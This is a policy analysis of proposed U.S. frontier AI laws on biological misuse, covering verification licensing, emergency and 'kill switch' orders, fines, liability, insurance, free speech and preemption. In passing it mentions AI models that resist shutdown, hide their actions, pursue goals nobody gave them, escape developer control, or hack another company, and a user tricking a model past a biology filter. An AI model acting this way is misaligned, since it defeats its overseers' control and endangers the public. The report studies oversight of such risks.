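The organisation would lose its licence for misleading the government, departing from its plan, losing its independence or using obsolete methods. It would also lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to lack acceptable protections, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer didn't carry out. This gives it a strong incentive to check models thoroughly, but also to protect itself by recommending a long list of fixes. The threat of losing the licence matters a great deal because the bill protects licensed organisations from lawsuits over catastrophes, except for deaths or serious injuries caused by wilful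 misconduct.

The system would start slowly. The Under Secretary has 180 days to write the licensing rules. Developers then have a year, starting when the first organisation with room for a client is licensed, and the first report could take another six months. If licensing took three months, the first report might arrive 27 months after the bill became law. Congress could shorten the wait by granting temporary licences to organisations that already test models for biological risk.

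### Who pays the reviewer, and who knows biology

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer pays its compliance auditor, but the payment may not depend on the result, and neither party may have a financial interest in the other. The Under Secretary would write rules on verification organisations' conflicts of interest and funding. These rules would stop crude bribery, but a developer could still decline to renew a demanding reviewer's contract. There may be only about five very large developers, so an organisation with two clients could lose half its income over one critical report.

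Anthropic's draft bill is weaker on this point. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the findings (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The draft has no licensing standards, and evaluators could certify themselves. Hashim quotes Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, who expects auditors to compete by offering "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

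It would be better for the agency to collect a fee from developers and assign the reviewer for a fixed term. Congress could extend the registration fee that the FRONTIER Act already charges large developers. But assignment would reduce the choice between rival methods and make a poor reviewer harder to replace. Limiting the term to two or three years would help with the second problem.

Few biologists are needed. If five developers each had two reports a year, and the biological part of each report took four specialists six weeks, the total would be 240 person-weeks a year, or between five and six full-time staff. Recruiting them would again be harder, because they must also be independent of the industry. Groups such as SecureBio have the expertise partly because they work with developers, and a strict rule on independence could exclude them.

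The bill lets a verification organisation subcontract specialised work if the subcontractor meets the same conflict-of-interest rules. The Under Secretary could allow past testing work if the organisation disclosed it and assigned different staff. The government could also lend specialists from the national laboratories, whose income doesn't depend on developers.

### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

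A verification organisation can only recommend changes, but Section 8 would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", whether the risk comes from development, release or use inside the company. The order could block only help with virology for unverified users and leave the rest of the model running.

The bill defines the phrase as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a risk of future harm, so a model that gives dangerous help today already presents one, even if an attack would take another year. This reading suits biology much better than a rule that the harm must be imminent. A developer could object that it leaves the word "imminent" with almost no meaning, so Congress should say which reading it intends.

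The Secretary can begin with a provisional order, which is based on a preliminary determination and lasts at most 45 days. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too imminent to allow this. The developer can request a hearing within ten days, and the Secretary must hold it and reach a decision within 30 days of the request. The Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order, but the hearing officer works for the Secretary's department.

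A final order requires written findings and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, with a new finding based on current facts. Each order must state the conditions for lifting it, which the June export order against Anthropic did not do.

Courts could not review a provisional order until a final order followed, except on constitutional grounds. They could overturn a final order if it was arbitrary or unlawful. A 45-day delay could take up a quarter of a leading model's time as the company's best product. That delay might be acceptable in a real emergency but would be very damaging if officials misused the power. Allowing a judge to review a provisional order after ten days would still let the government act first.

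U.S. Representative Lori Trahan's summary describes section 8 as the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model on these grounds. That would prevent another improvised order if officials gave imminent catastrophic risk as the reason. But the June order cited the danger that foreign military intelligence would use the models, and Commerce might avoid section 8 by giving that reason again.

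### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill on 23 July 2026 that would create a different emergency power. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that they did so days after a frontier model hacked another AI company. Writing in support of the bill, Lieu called the June export order "a blunt trade instrument" and argued that an emergency is the wrong time to invent a procedure.

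The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large AI companies to be able to suspend an account, cut off a pattern of use or shut a model down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after a "covered incident". The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours. A request left unanswered after five days would count as refused, and the company could go to a federal appeals court. The bill sets no expiry date for orders.

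Most of the incidents the bill covers involve a model that resists shutdown, hides what it is doing or pursues goals nobody gave it. The category most relevant to biology is conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. This might include a model that a user has tricked into helping with a weapon, but only after the attack. The bill therefore offers little protection against a biological weapon that someone is still making.

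The bill covers systems whose training compute would cost more than $100 million at current cloud prices, and companies with at least $500 million in revenue from them. With the chips in the earlier example, $100 million buys about 7 × 10^25 operations at $2 per chip-hour and twice as many at $1. The compute threshold therefore rises as prices fall, though Homeland Security could revise the definition every year. The bill does not cover developers that only publish weights, because it applies to companies that offer a model through a hosted service or something similar.

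The graduated steps are still worth copying. If a model gives out dangerous biological help, a company that can block one pattern of use within minutes can respond without cutting off everyone else.

### Anthropic's draft and its critics

Stanciuc reports that Anthropic's draft would let the government block a model only over an imminent risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court for the order and prove its case.

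Hashim reports that the court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators. It would also have to consider how an order would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Hashim also considers the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on company security and on models that escape containment.

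*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a statement defending the approach from Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team. Cimino compared it to the way courts handle urgent workplace and chemical dangers, and argued that a power to halt models needs protection against abuse. Cimino also conceded that the bar must not be so high that nobody uses the power, said the casualty threshold should probably be reconsidered, and promised to revise the wording on state law. Mowshowitz replies that frontier AI can cause irreversible mistakes, so the government should take the model down before arguing the case.

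The word "imminent" in the draft is probably a bigger obstacle to stopping a biological plot early than the need to go to court. Judges can issue temporary orders within hours, and a short wait matters less for a biological weapon than for a cyberattack already under way. The exception is an open-weight model that the developer plans to publish the next morning.

Commerce might also lack the evidence to persuade a judge. Mowshowitz notes that the government's only source of information inside the company would probably be the evaluator the company chose. The draft requires evaluators to report an imminent risk within 72 hours, but an evaluator that certified itself and wants the company to hire it again may be slow to identify such a risk.

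**Three ways to stop a model**

| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Commerce Secretary | Homeland Security Secretary | Federal court, on Commerce's petition |
| Trigger | A present or impending catastrophic risk | A covered incident that has already occurred | A foreseeable and imminent risk of mass harm |
| Could it stop biological help a year before an attack? | Probably | Probably not | Probably not |
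| Independent court review | After a final order | After the order | Before any order |

### An invented incident, day by day

Suppose the July text of the FRONTIER Act is fully in force. A very large developer discovers that someone using a false identity got past its biology filter and received weeks of help with failed experiments. The table shows how the Act would apply to this case and where California's SB 53 would differ.

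**Deadlines after a leak of biological help**

| Day | What happens | FRONTIER Act | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The developer finds the conversations and closes the account | No report required | No report required |
| 5 | The verification organisation learns of the leak and finds an imminent catastrophic risk | Referral to the Secretary due by day 8; supplemental report by day 12 | No verification organisation |
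| 9 | The Secretary blocks advanced biology help for unverified users | Provisional order takes effect; Congress must receive a copy by day 12 | No emergency power |
| 16 | The developer installs a better filter and asks the Secretary to lift the order | Answer due by day 30 | No equivalent |
| 19 | The developer asks for a hearing | Last day to ask; decision due by day 49 | No equivalent |
| 30 | The Secretary lifts the order | Congress must hear by day 37 | No equivalent |
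| 100 | The former user carries out an attack that seriously injures 60 people | Reporting period has not begun, because the developer doesn't know of the link | Same |
| 110 | Police trace the attacker to the account and tell the developer | Report due by day 113 | Report due by day 125 |

If the Secretary had refused to lift the order on day 30, it would have expired on day 54 unless a final order replaced it. A final order issued on day 54 would have lasted until day 144, and the developer could then have gone to court. If the developer had asked for the hearing on day 10, it could have forced a decision by day 40 and ended the provisional order by day 47.

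The early steps depend on the verification organisation noticing the leak, because the developer had no duty to report it. A developer below the "very large" threshold would not have such an organisation, so the Commerce Department might not have learned of the leak until after the attack. If the law had required developers to report near misses, the Under Secretary would have received a report by day 3.

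Even a quick order to stop would have protected only against later users, because this one already had the advice. If the developer had told the FBI on day 0, investigators would have had 100 days to find the attacker, but neither law required the developer to do so.

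## Penalties, liability and constitutional limits

A developer that breaks a frontier AI law may have to pay a fine. If someone uses its model to help carry out an attack, the victims may also sue the developer. In the United States, the constitutional right to free speech limits what lawmakers can require of developers, and Congress can override state laws.

### What a breach would cost

Suppose a developer with $5 billion in yearly revenue promises to test every model for biological risk, then sells a new model for 30 days before anyone finds out it skipped the test. California could fine it up to $1 million per violation. New York's amended law allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The European Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks the AI Act up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is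 higher.

The July text of the FRONTIER Act would allow daily penalties of up to $1 million per violation for most breaches and up to $10 million for defying an emergency order, according to U.S. Representative Lori Trahan's summary.

**Largest fine for a 30-day breach by a developer with $5 billion in revenue**

| Law or bill | Largest fine | Share of yearly revenue | Time needed to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
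| SB 53 | $1 million | 0.02% | Under 2 hours |
| RAISE Act, first violation | $1 million | 0.02% | Under 2 hours |
| RAISE Act, later violation | $3 million | 0.06% | About 5 hours |
| FRONTIER Act, most duties | $30 million | 0.6% | About 2 days |
| EU AI Act | $150 million | 3% | About 11 days |
| FRONTIER Act, defying an emergency order | $300 million | 6% | About 22 days |

The table treats the breach as a single violation. A state might count the skipped test and a false statement about it as two violations, which would double California's figure.

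Whether these sums would change the developer's conduct depends on how much it gains from the breach. If the test would have delayed the release by 30 days, and the model earns $5 million a day in profit, the developer gains $150 million by skipping the test. The state fines are tiny by comparison, and the ordinary FRONTIER Act fine would still leave the developer $120 million ahead. The EU's maximum fine would at most cancel the gain, and only if the Commission caught every such breach and always imposed the maximum. Defying an emergency order would probably lose the developer money, because the fine is twice the gain and officials can easily see whether a model is still on sale. Wilful defiance would also be a crime.

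But most duties cost much less than a month's delay. The ten-person compliance team in an earlier example costs $3 million a year. A $30 million fine would justify that expense if the chance of being caught were above 10%, but a $1 million fine would not, even if detection were certain. Companies also obey laws to protect their reputations, and victims could cite a violation as evidence of carelessness. SB 53's fines apply only to large frontier developers, so a smaller developer that never publishes its transparency report risks no fine under that law.

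A better maximum would be a share of revenue or the profit from the breach, whichever is higher. Courts should also be able to order a company to comply. The June draft of the federal bill provided for such injunctions, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026).

### Suing the developer after an attack

Victims would probably begin with a negligence claim. They would have to show that the developer owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions, and caused their losses by that failure. The developer would reply that the attacker caused the losses. American courts often hold that a deliberate crime breaks the causal link between a company's carelessness and the harm, unless the company should have guarded against that kind of crime.

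Whether a company is liable for an attack carried out by others can depend on whether it could have foreseen the attack. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, victims sued the manufacturer of fertiliser used in the bomb, but a federal appeals court rejected the claim in 1998, holding that the manufacturer could not have foreseen the attack. In 2003, a federal judge let victims of the September 11 attacks proceed with claims against airlines and the aircraft maker Boeing, reasoning that a crash was a foreseeable result of letting hijackers reach the cockpit.

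A frontier developer looks more like the airlines. Its own safety framework lists biological attack among the dangers its safeguards are meant to prevent, so it could hardly call such an attack unforeseeable. Unlike the fertiliser manufacturer, it may also have had the attacker's conversations on its servers. A developer that only published the model's weights would not have those conversations, so it has a better defence on that point.

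Strict liability would make a developer pay for harm without proof that it was at fault. American courts apply it to a few unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. They are less willing to apply it to activities in common use, as chatbots are, so extending it to AI would probably take a statute. Supporters can argue that the developer profits from the risk and knows most about it, while the victims had no way to protect themselves. Strict liability would also make a developer consider whether to release a model at all, a choice courts rarely examine in negligence cases. Opponents can answer that after an attack, a careful developer would pay as much as a careless one, and that fear of ruin could keep useful models off the market.

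Product liability lies between the two. A company pays if its product was defective, but when the alleged defect is in the design, American courts usually ask whether a safer design was feasible, which resembles a negligence test. Courts have not settled whether software is a product. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over a teenager's suicide proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI. Illinois legislators proposed settling the question for AI with a bill on defective design, which went to a Senate committee in February, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3502* (2026).

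The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. Victims need not prove fault, and a court may presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. A third party's contribution to the harm does not reduce the manufacturer's liability. The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which could lead to disputes over whether the exclusion covers companies that give away model weights to promote a paid service.

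According to Hashim and colleagues, the draft SAFE AI Act in Congress would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. That rule suits cases where a model breaks into another company's computers on its own, but it may not cover biological misuse, in which a person acts on the model's advice.

### Proving that the model made a difference

Even if the attacker's crime does not defeat the claim, victims normally have to show that the attack would probably have failed without the model. If a model raises an attacker's chance of success from 5% to 8%, as in the earlier example, the probability that a successful attack depended on the model is 37.5%, so the victims would lose. A model would have to more than double the chance of success before statistics alone could prove the case. Even the Active Site trial was too small to detect a doubling reliably,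 so existing studies would not help victims much.

Conversation records could help plaintiffs more than statistics would. If the records show that the attacker failed for four months, asked the model why, and succeeded a week after following its answer, a jury may not need statistics to decide that the model made the difference. But a developer may have deleted the conversations, and it has no record of them if the attacker ran an open-weight model at home. A law could require developers to keep flagged conversations for several years, and let courts presume that the model made the difference if a developer destroyed records it had to keep.

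Another solution is to make the developer pay in proportion to the risk it added. For an attack that caused $2 billion in losses, the developer in the example would pay 37.5%, or $750 million. Over many attacks, its payments would equal the harm its model added. As a loose precedent, the California Supreme Court in 1980 let people harmed by a drug recover from several manufacturers according to market share, because they could not prove whose pills had caused the injury. Few courts would apply this approach to AI without a statute, and the percentage would depend on contested estimates of uplift.

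### Losses that no company could pay

A company can't lose more than it owns, so once a harm is large enough to bankrupt it, the prospect of a larger one gives it no more reason to be careful. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. Suppose a developer is worth $50 billion and its model creates a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a million deaths, as in the earlier duty-of-care example. At $13 million a death, the harm would be $13 trillion. But the owners would lose only $50 billion, so their expected loss is $50 million a year. A filter that removes 90% of the risk would save them $45 million a year and cost $100 million. They would be better off without it, even though it would prevent $11.7 billion in expected harm a year.

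The threat of lawsuits therefore can't replace duties that apply before release. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts add punitive damages in smaller cases where a system came close to causing a catastrophe, so that companies pay for the risk while they still can. That would be hard to apply to biological weapons, because a failed plot usually leaves no injured person to sue.

Governments could also require developers to carry insurance, which would make them pay in advance for the harm they might cause. The nearest model is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which covers American nuclear power. The operator of each large reactor must buy about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, all the operators contribute, up to a total of roughly $16 billion. They are not liable for anything above that total, and Congress decides what to do about the rest.

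Suppose five AI developers each had to buy $1 billion of insurance and promise to pay up to $5 billion more after an attack involving any of the five developers' models. The responsible developer's insurer would pay the first $1 billion, and the five developers together would pay up to $25 billion more. That would be enough for an attack that killed 1,000 people and caused $13 billion in harm, but it would cover only 0.2% of the harm from a million deaths. Each developer would also have a reason to watch the others, since it would help pay for their mistakes.

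The premiums alone would have little effect. If the chance of a claim were 1 in 1,000 each year, a fair premium for $1 billion of cover would be $1 million a year, and the $100 million filter would cut that by only $900,000. An insurer could do more by refusing to cover a developer that had no filter. But insurers have no history of claims to estimate this risk from, and many commercial policies exclude biological attacks. If no insurer would sell the cover, a duty to buy it would amount to a ban, so Congress would probably have to offer government reinsurance.

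### Shielding developers that follow the rules

Some proposals would reduce developers' liability. Illinois Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced SB 3444 on 4 February 2026, and OpenAI backed it, PPC Land reported. Under the bill, a developer would not be liable for "critical harms", which include mass casualties, if it did not cause them intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and transparency reports. A developer could also qualify by agreeing to follow the EU's safety requirements or making a suitable agreement with a federal agency, according to BillTrack50.

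The bill set a very low standard for developers. A developer that published a protocol and then carelessly left its biology filter broken for a month would be negligent but probably not reckless, so the victims would get nothing. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the bill was unlikely to pass. Anthropic supported a rival bill, SB 3261, which would have required developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, and made them liable for certain harms to children.

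The Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026) lists the bill's last action as its referral to the Senate's AI and Social Media committee on 18 February. The bill was still in committee in April, and Illinois enacted a different frontier AI law, SB 315, in July.

A liability shield could still be useful if developers had to qualify for it. Without one, a company that has spent heavily on good safeguards doesn't know whether a jury will call them inadequate after an attack. The SAFETY Act of 2002 limits lawsuits over anti-terrorism products, but only if the Department of Homeland Security has reviewed the product and the seller carries insurance. An AI law could similarly cap a developer's liability if its safeguards had passed the government's current attack tests and it had paid into an insurance pool. The cap should not apply if the developer hid a weakness or knew of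 one and failed to fix it.

The White House has favoured broader protection for developers. Its National Policy Framework of 20 March 2026 recommended that states not hold developers liable for third parties' unlawful use of their models (Tran, 2026, *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?*). Those third parties would include anyone who makes a biological weapon with a model's help. If Congress adopted this recommendation without an exception, it would end most state-law claims over biological misuse, even where the developer had been careless.

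President Trump's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, adopted its charter in October (Gold 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). In November it urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for AI companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. These could include biological misuse, but it is unconfirmed whether the recommendation extends beyond cyberattacks. Regulatory liability normally means penalties from agencies, so the recommendation would not stop victims from suing.

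American pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation through a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty for it. A similar rule for AI could encourage developers to report cases where a user obtained dangerous biological help. No American law now requires such reports. The rule should waive the fine for the reported mistake but not for failing to fix it.

### Whether a model's answers are protected speech

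The First Amendment limits the government, so a developer may choose to block biology questions, but a law requiring it to do so would raise a constitutional issue. Courts usually apply "strict scrutiny" to laws that restrict speech because of its content, which means the government must show that the law serves a compelling interest and is written narrowly to do so.

Developers can argue that the First Amendment protects a model's answers. The Supreme Court held in 2011 that creating and sharing information is speech, and its cases also recognise a right to receive information. Developers choose what their models will and won't discuss, somewhat as editors choose what to print. Opponents can reply that no person chooses the words of a particular answer, and that the developer often can't predict them. In the Character.AI case, the judge was not prepared to hold at that early stage that the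 chatbot's output was speech. The Supreme Court has not decided the question.

Even if a model's answers are speech, the Constitution doesn't protect all instructions for violence. In 1979 a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case after others published similar information, so no higher court ruled on it. In 1997 a federal appeals court let victims' families sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it intended to help murderers. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving expert advice to designated foreign terrorist groups, even for peaceful purposes.

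These decisions are of limited help to the government, because the publisher had conceded intent and the terrorism law applied only to people who knew which kind of group they were helping. A developer has neither intent nor knowledge when a stranger tricks its model. Developers would also cite a 1991 appeals court decision that a publisher had no duty to check the accuracy of a mushroom guide, even though two readers became seriously ill after relying on it. But a model can tell a user why an experiment failed, which a book can't do, so courts may see that help as a service rather than a published text.

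### Which duties are most exposed

The risk of a legal challenge varies considerably between requirements. Requiring developers to report test results confidentially probably carries the least risk, and banning them from publishing model weights probably carries the most.

**Free speech arguments about three duties**

| Duty | Developer's argument | Government's argument |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing risk assessments | The state may not force a company to express opinions | Companies must often disclose facts about their products |
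| Blocking dangerous answers | The rule restricts speech because of its content | Preventing mass death is a compelling interest, and the rule covers little else |
| Not publishing weights | The rule stops publication in advance | Weights are a working tool that nobody reads |

The Supreme Court allows laws that require companies to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what they sell. In 2024 the federal appeals court that covers California took a stricter view of requirements in two of the state's internet laws, finding that they probably violated the First Amendment because they made companies give opinions on contested subjects. One law made social media companies report how they define hate speech and similar categories, and the other made websites assess the risk that children would see harmful material.

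A developer could cite those decisions to challenge SB 53's duty to publish an assessment of catastrophic risk. California could answer that whether a model helps people make weapons is a question about the product, not about which opinions are acceptable. Legislators can reduce the legal risk by requiring developers to publish facts, such as the number of test participants and their scores, and to send judgements about acceptable risk only to the regulator.

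Courts would decide most challenges to limits on output by how narrow the limits are. They would probably strike down a rule against "assistance with virology" because it would block a great deal of teaching. A requirement that models resist expert attacks seeking serious help with a weapon, while still answering most of the questions working biologists ask, would have a much better chance of being upheld. The availability of the same facts in a library would weaken the government's case, so it would need evidence that the model provides help beyond what a library offers.

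Bans on publishing weights may also be hard to defend because courts are especially hostile to rules that stop publication in advance. In 2000 an appeals court held that the source code of encryption software is protected speech, since programmers use code to exchange ideas. Researchers share weights partly to exchange ideas too. But in 2001 another appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, reasoning that the government may regulate what code does even if code is also speech. In 2016 a third declined to lift federal export controls on computer files for printing guns while a lawsuit continued, without deciding whether the controls were constitutional. Model weights are even further from ordinary speech than these programs, since no person can read them.

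Procedure would also matter. In a 1965 case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required the censor to go to court promptly and prove its case. A law that let officials block the release of a model's weights for months without a hearing before a judge would be vulnerable in court. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders are somewhat safer, because a developer could challenge even a provisional order on constitutional grounds. A ban would be safer still if it covered only models that had failed a published test and a judge had to rule within weeks.

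### What federal law would take from the states

Congress can decide how much state law a federal act displaces. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the June draft of the Great American AI Act the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but "net-negative as written" because its three-year preemption of state law was so broad. The sponsors spent seven weeks consulting critics and narrowed the preemption, according to Capitol Releases.

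Section 9 of the July bill would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. According to U.S. Representative Lori Trahan's summary, states would keep their generally applicable laws, their rules for people who deploy or use AI, protections for minors, and control over their own purchases. Negligence suits would therefore probably survive. A state requirement to have a biology filter might also survive because safeguards are not among the three areas, though developers would surely argue that safeguards overlap with them.

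The FRONTIER Act would leave some companies with fewer duties than they have now. For example, California and New York require a developer with $600 million in yearly revenue and $900 million in AI spending over three years to write and follow a safety framework. The bill would override that requirement but would not impose its own, because the developer has spent less than $1 billion. Congress could avoid this by displacing a state duty only for companies that have an equivalent federal one. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation objected to the July preemption clause.

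By December, Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act so that it would no longer override stronger state laws. Representative Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill, according to Hashim and colleagues.

President Trump has also tried to restrain the states without Congress. In December 2025 he signed an executive order that aimed at a "minimally burdensome" national policy, as Jung (2026) recounts in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*. The order told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify laws it considered too onerous. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* adds that the order threatened to withhold federal funds, and that the White House directly pressured Republican allies in states such as Florida and Utah.

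An executive order can't repeal a state law. To block California's SB 53, the Justice Department would have to persuade a court that it conflicts with a federal statute or the Constitution, and there is no federal statute on frontier AI. The department could argue that SB 53 regulates commerce across the whole country. But in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California rule on how farmers raise pigs, although most of the pork sold in the state came from elsewhere. Jung, of the think tank TechFreedom, concludes that preemption will need a bipartisan compromise in Congress.

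### One national rule or a federal minimum

Supporters of a single rule point out that a developer trains one model for the whole country. Fifty sets of tests and definitions would cost money without making that model safer, and small companies would find them hardest to follow. In a statement from the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, Representative Scott Peters, a Democrat and co-sponsor of the July bill, praised its "clear, uniform" standards. A further argument for biology is that only the federal government has classified intelligence about weapons programmes, and that sharing dangerous test questions with fifty state agencies would make leaks more likely.

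So far, though, the states' laws have been largely compatible. States have copied one another's definitions, and a company that reports an incident within New York's 72-hour deadline also meets California's 15-day deadline. CSIS found that the most demanding state proposals failed, while modest ones that mirror existing industry practice became law. Companies would face a real conflict only if one state forbade what another required, or if several states demanded their own tests before release.

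Under a federal minimum, states could add duties but not remove any. This would protect the public if Congress set a weak standard or an administration declined to enforce it. States can also move sooner. In *The Myth of Inevitability*, Rubenstein (2026) argues that unless Congress acts, states have an opportunity and perhaps a moral duty to protect their citizens. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) emphasises that how California carries out SB 53 will affect AI governance elsewhere in the country and abroad. A national rule that froze state law in 2026 would have cut off California's work on SB 53 in its first year.

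The drawback of a minimum is that a single large state could set policy for everyone. If California banned open-weight models above some level of capability, developers could hardly publish weights only in the other 49 states, whose residents would have had no vote on the ban.

The best division between federal and state law probably depends on the duty. Biological tests, approval before release and emergency orders should be federal, because they need secret information and a single answer for each model. States could keep their own rules on frameworks, incident reports, whistleblowers and liability, where a stricter law in one state seldom makes it impossible to obey another state's law. Their attorneys general could also help enforce the federal law, and the July bill would let them opt in to do so. To reduce duplicate paperwork, a state could accept a federal report in place of its own.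 SB 53 already lets California's Office of Emergency Services do this for incident reports if the federal requirement is at least as strict.
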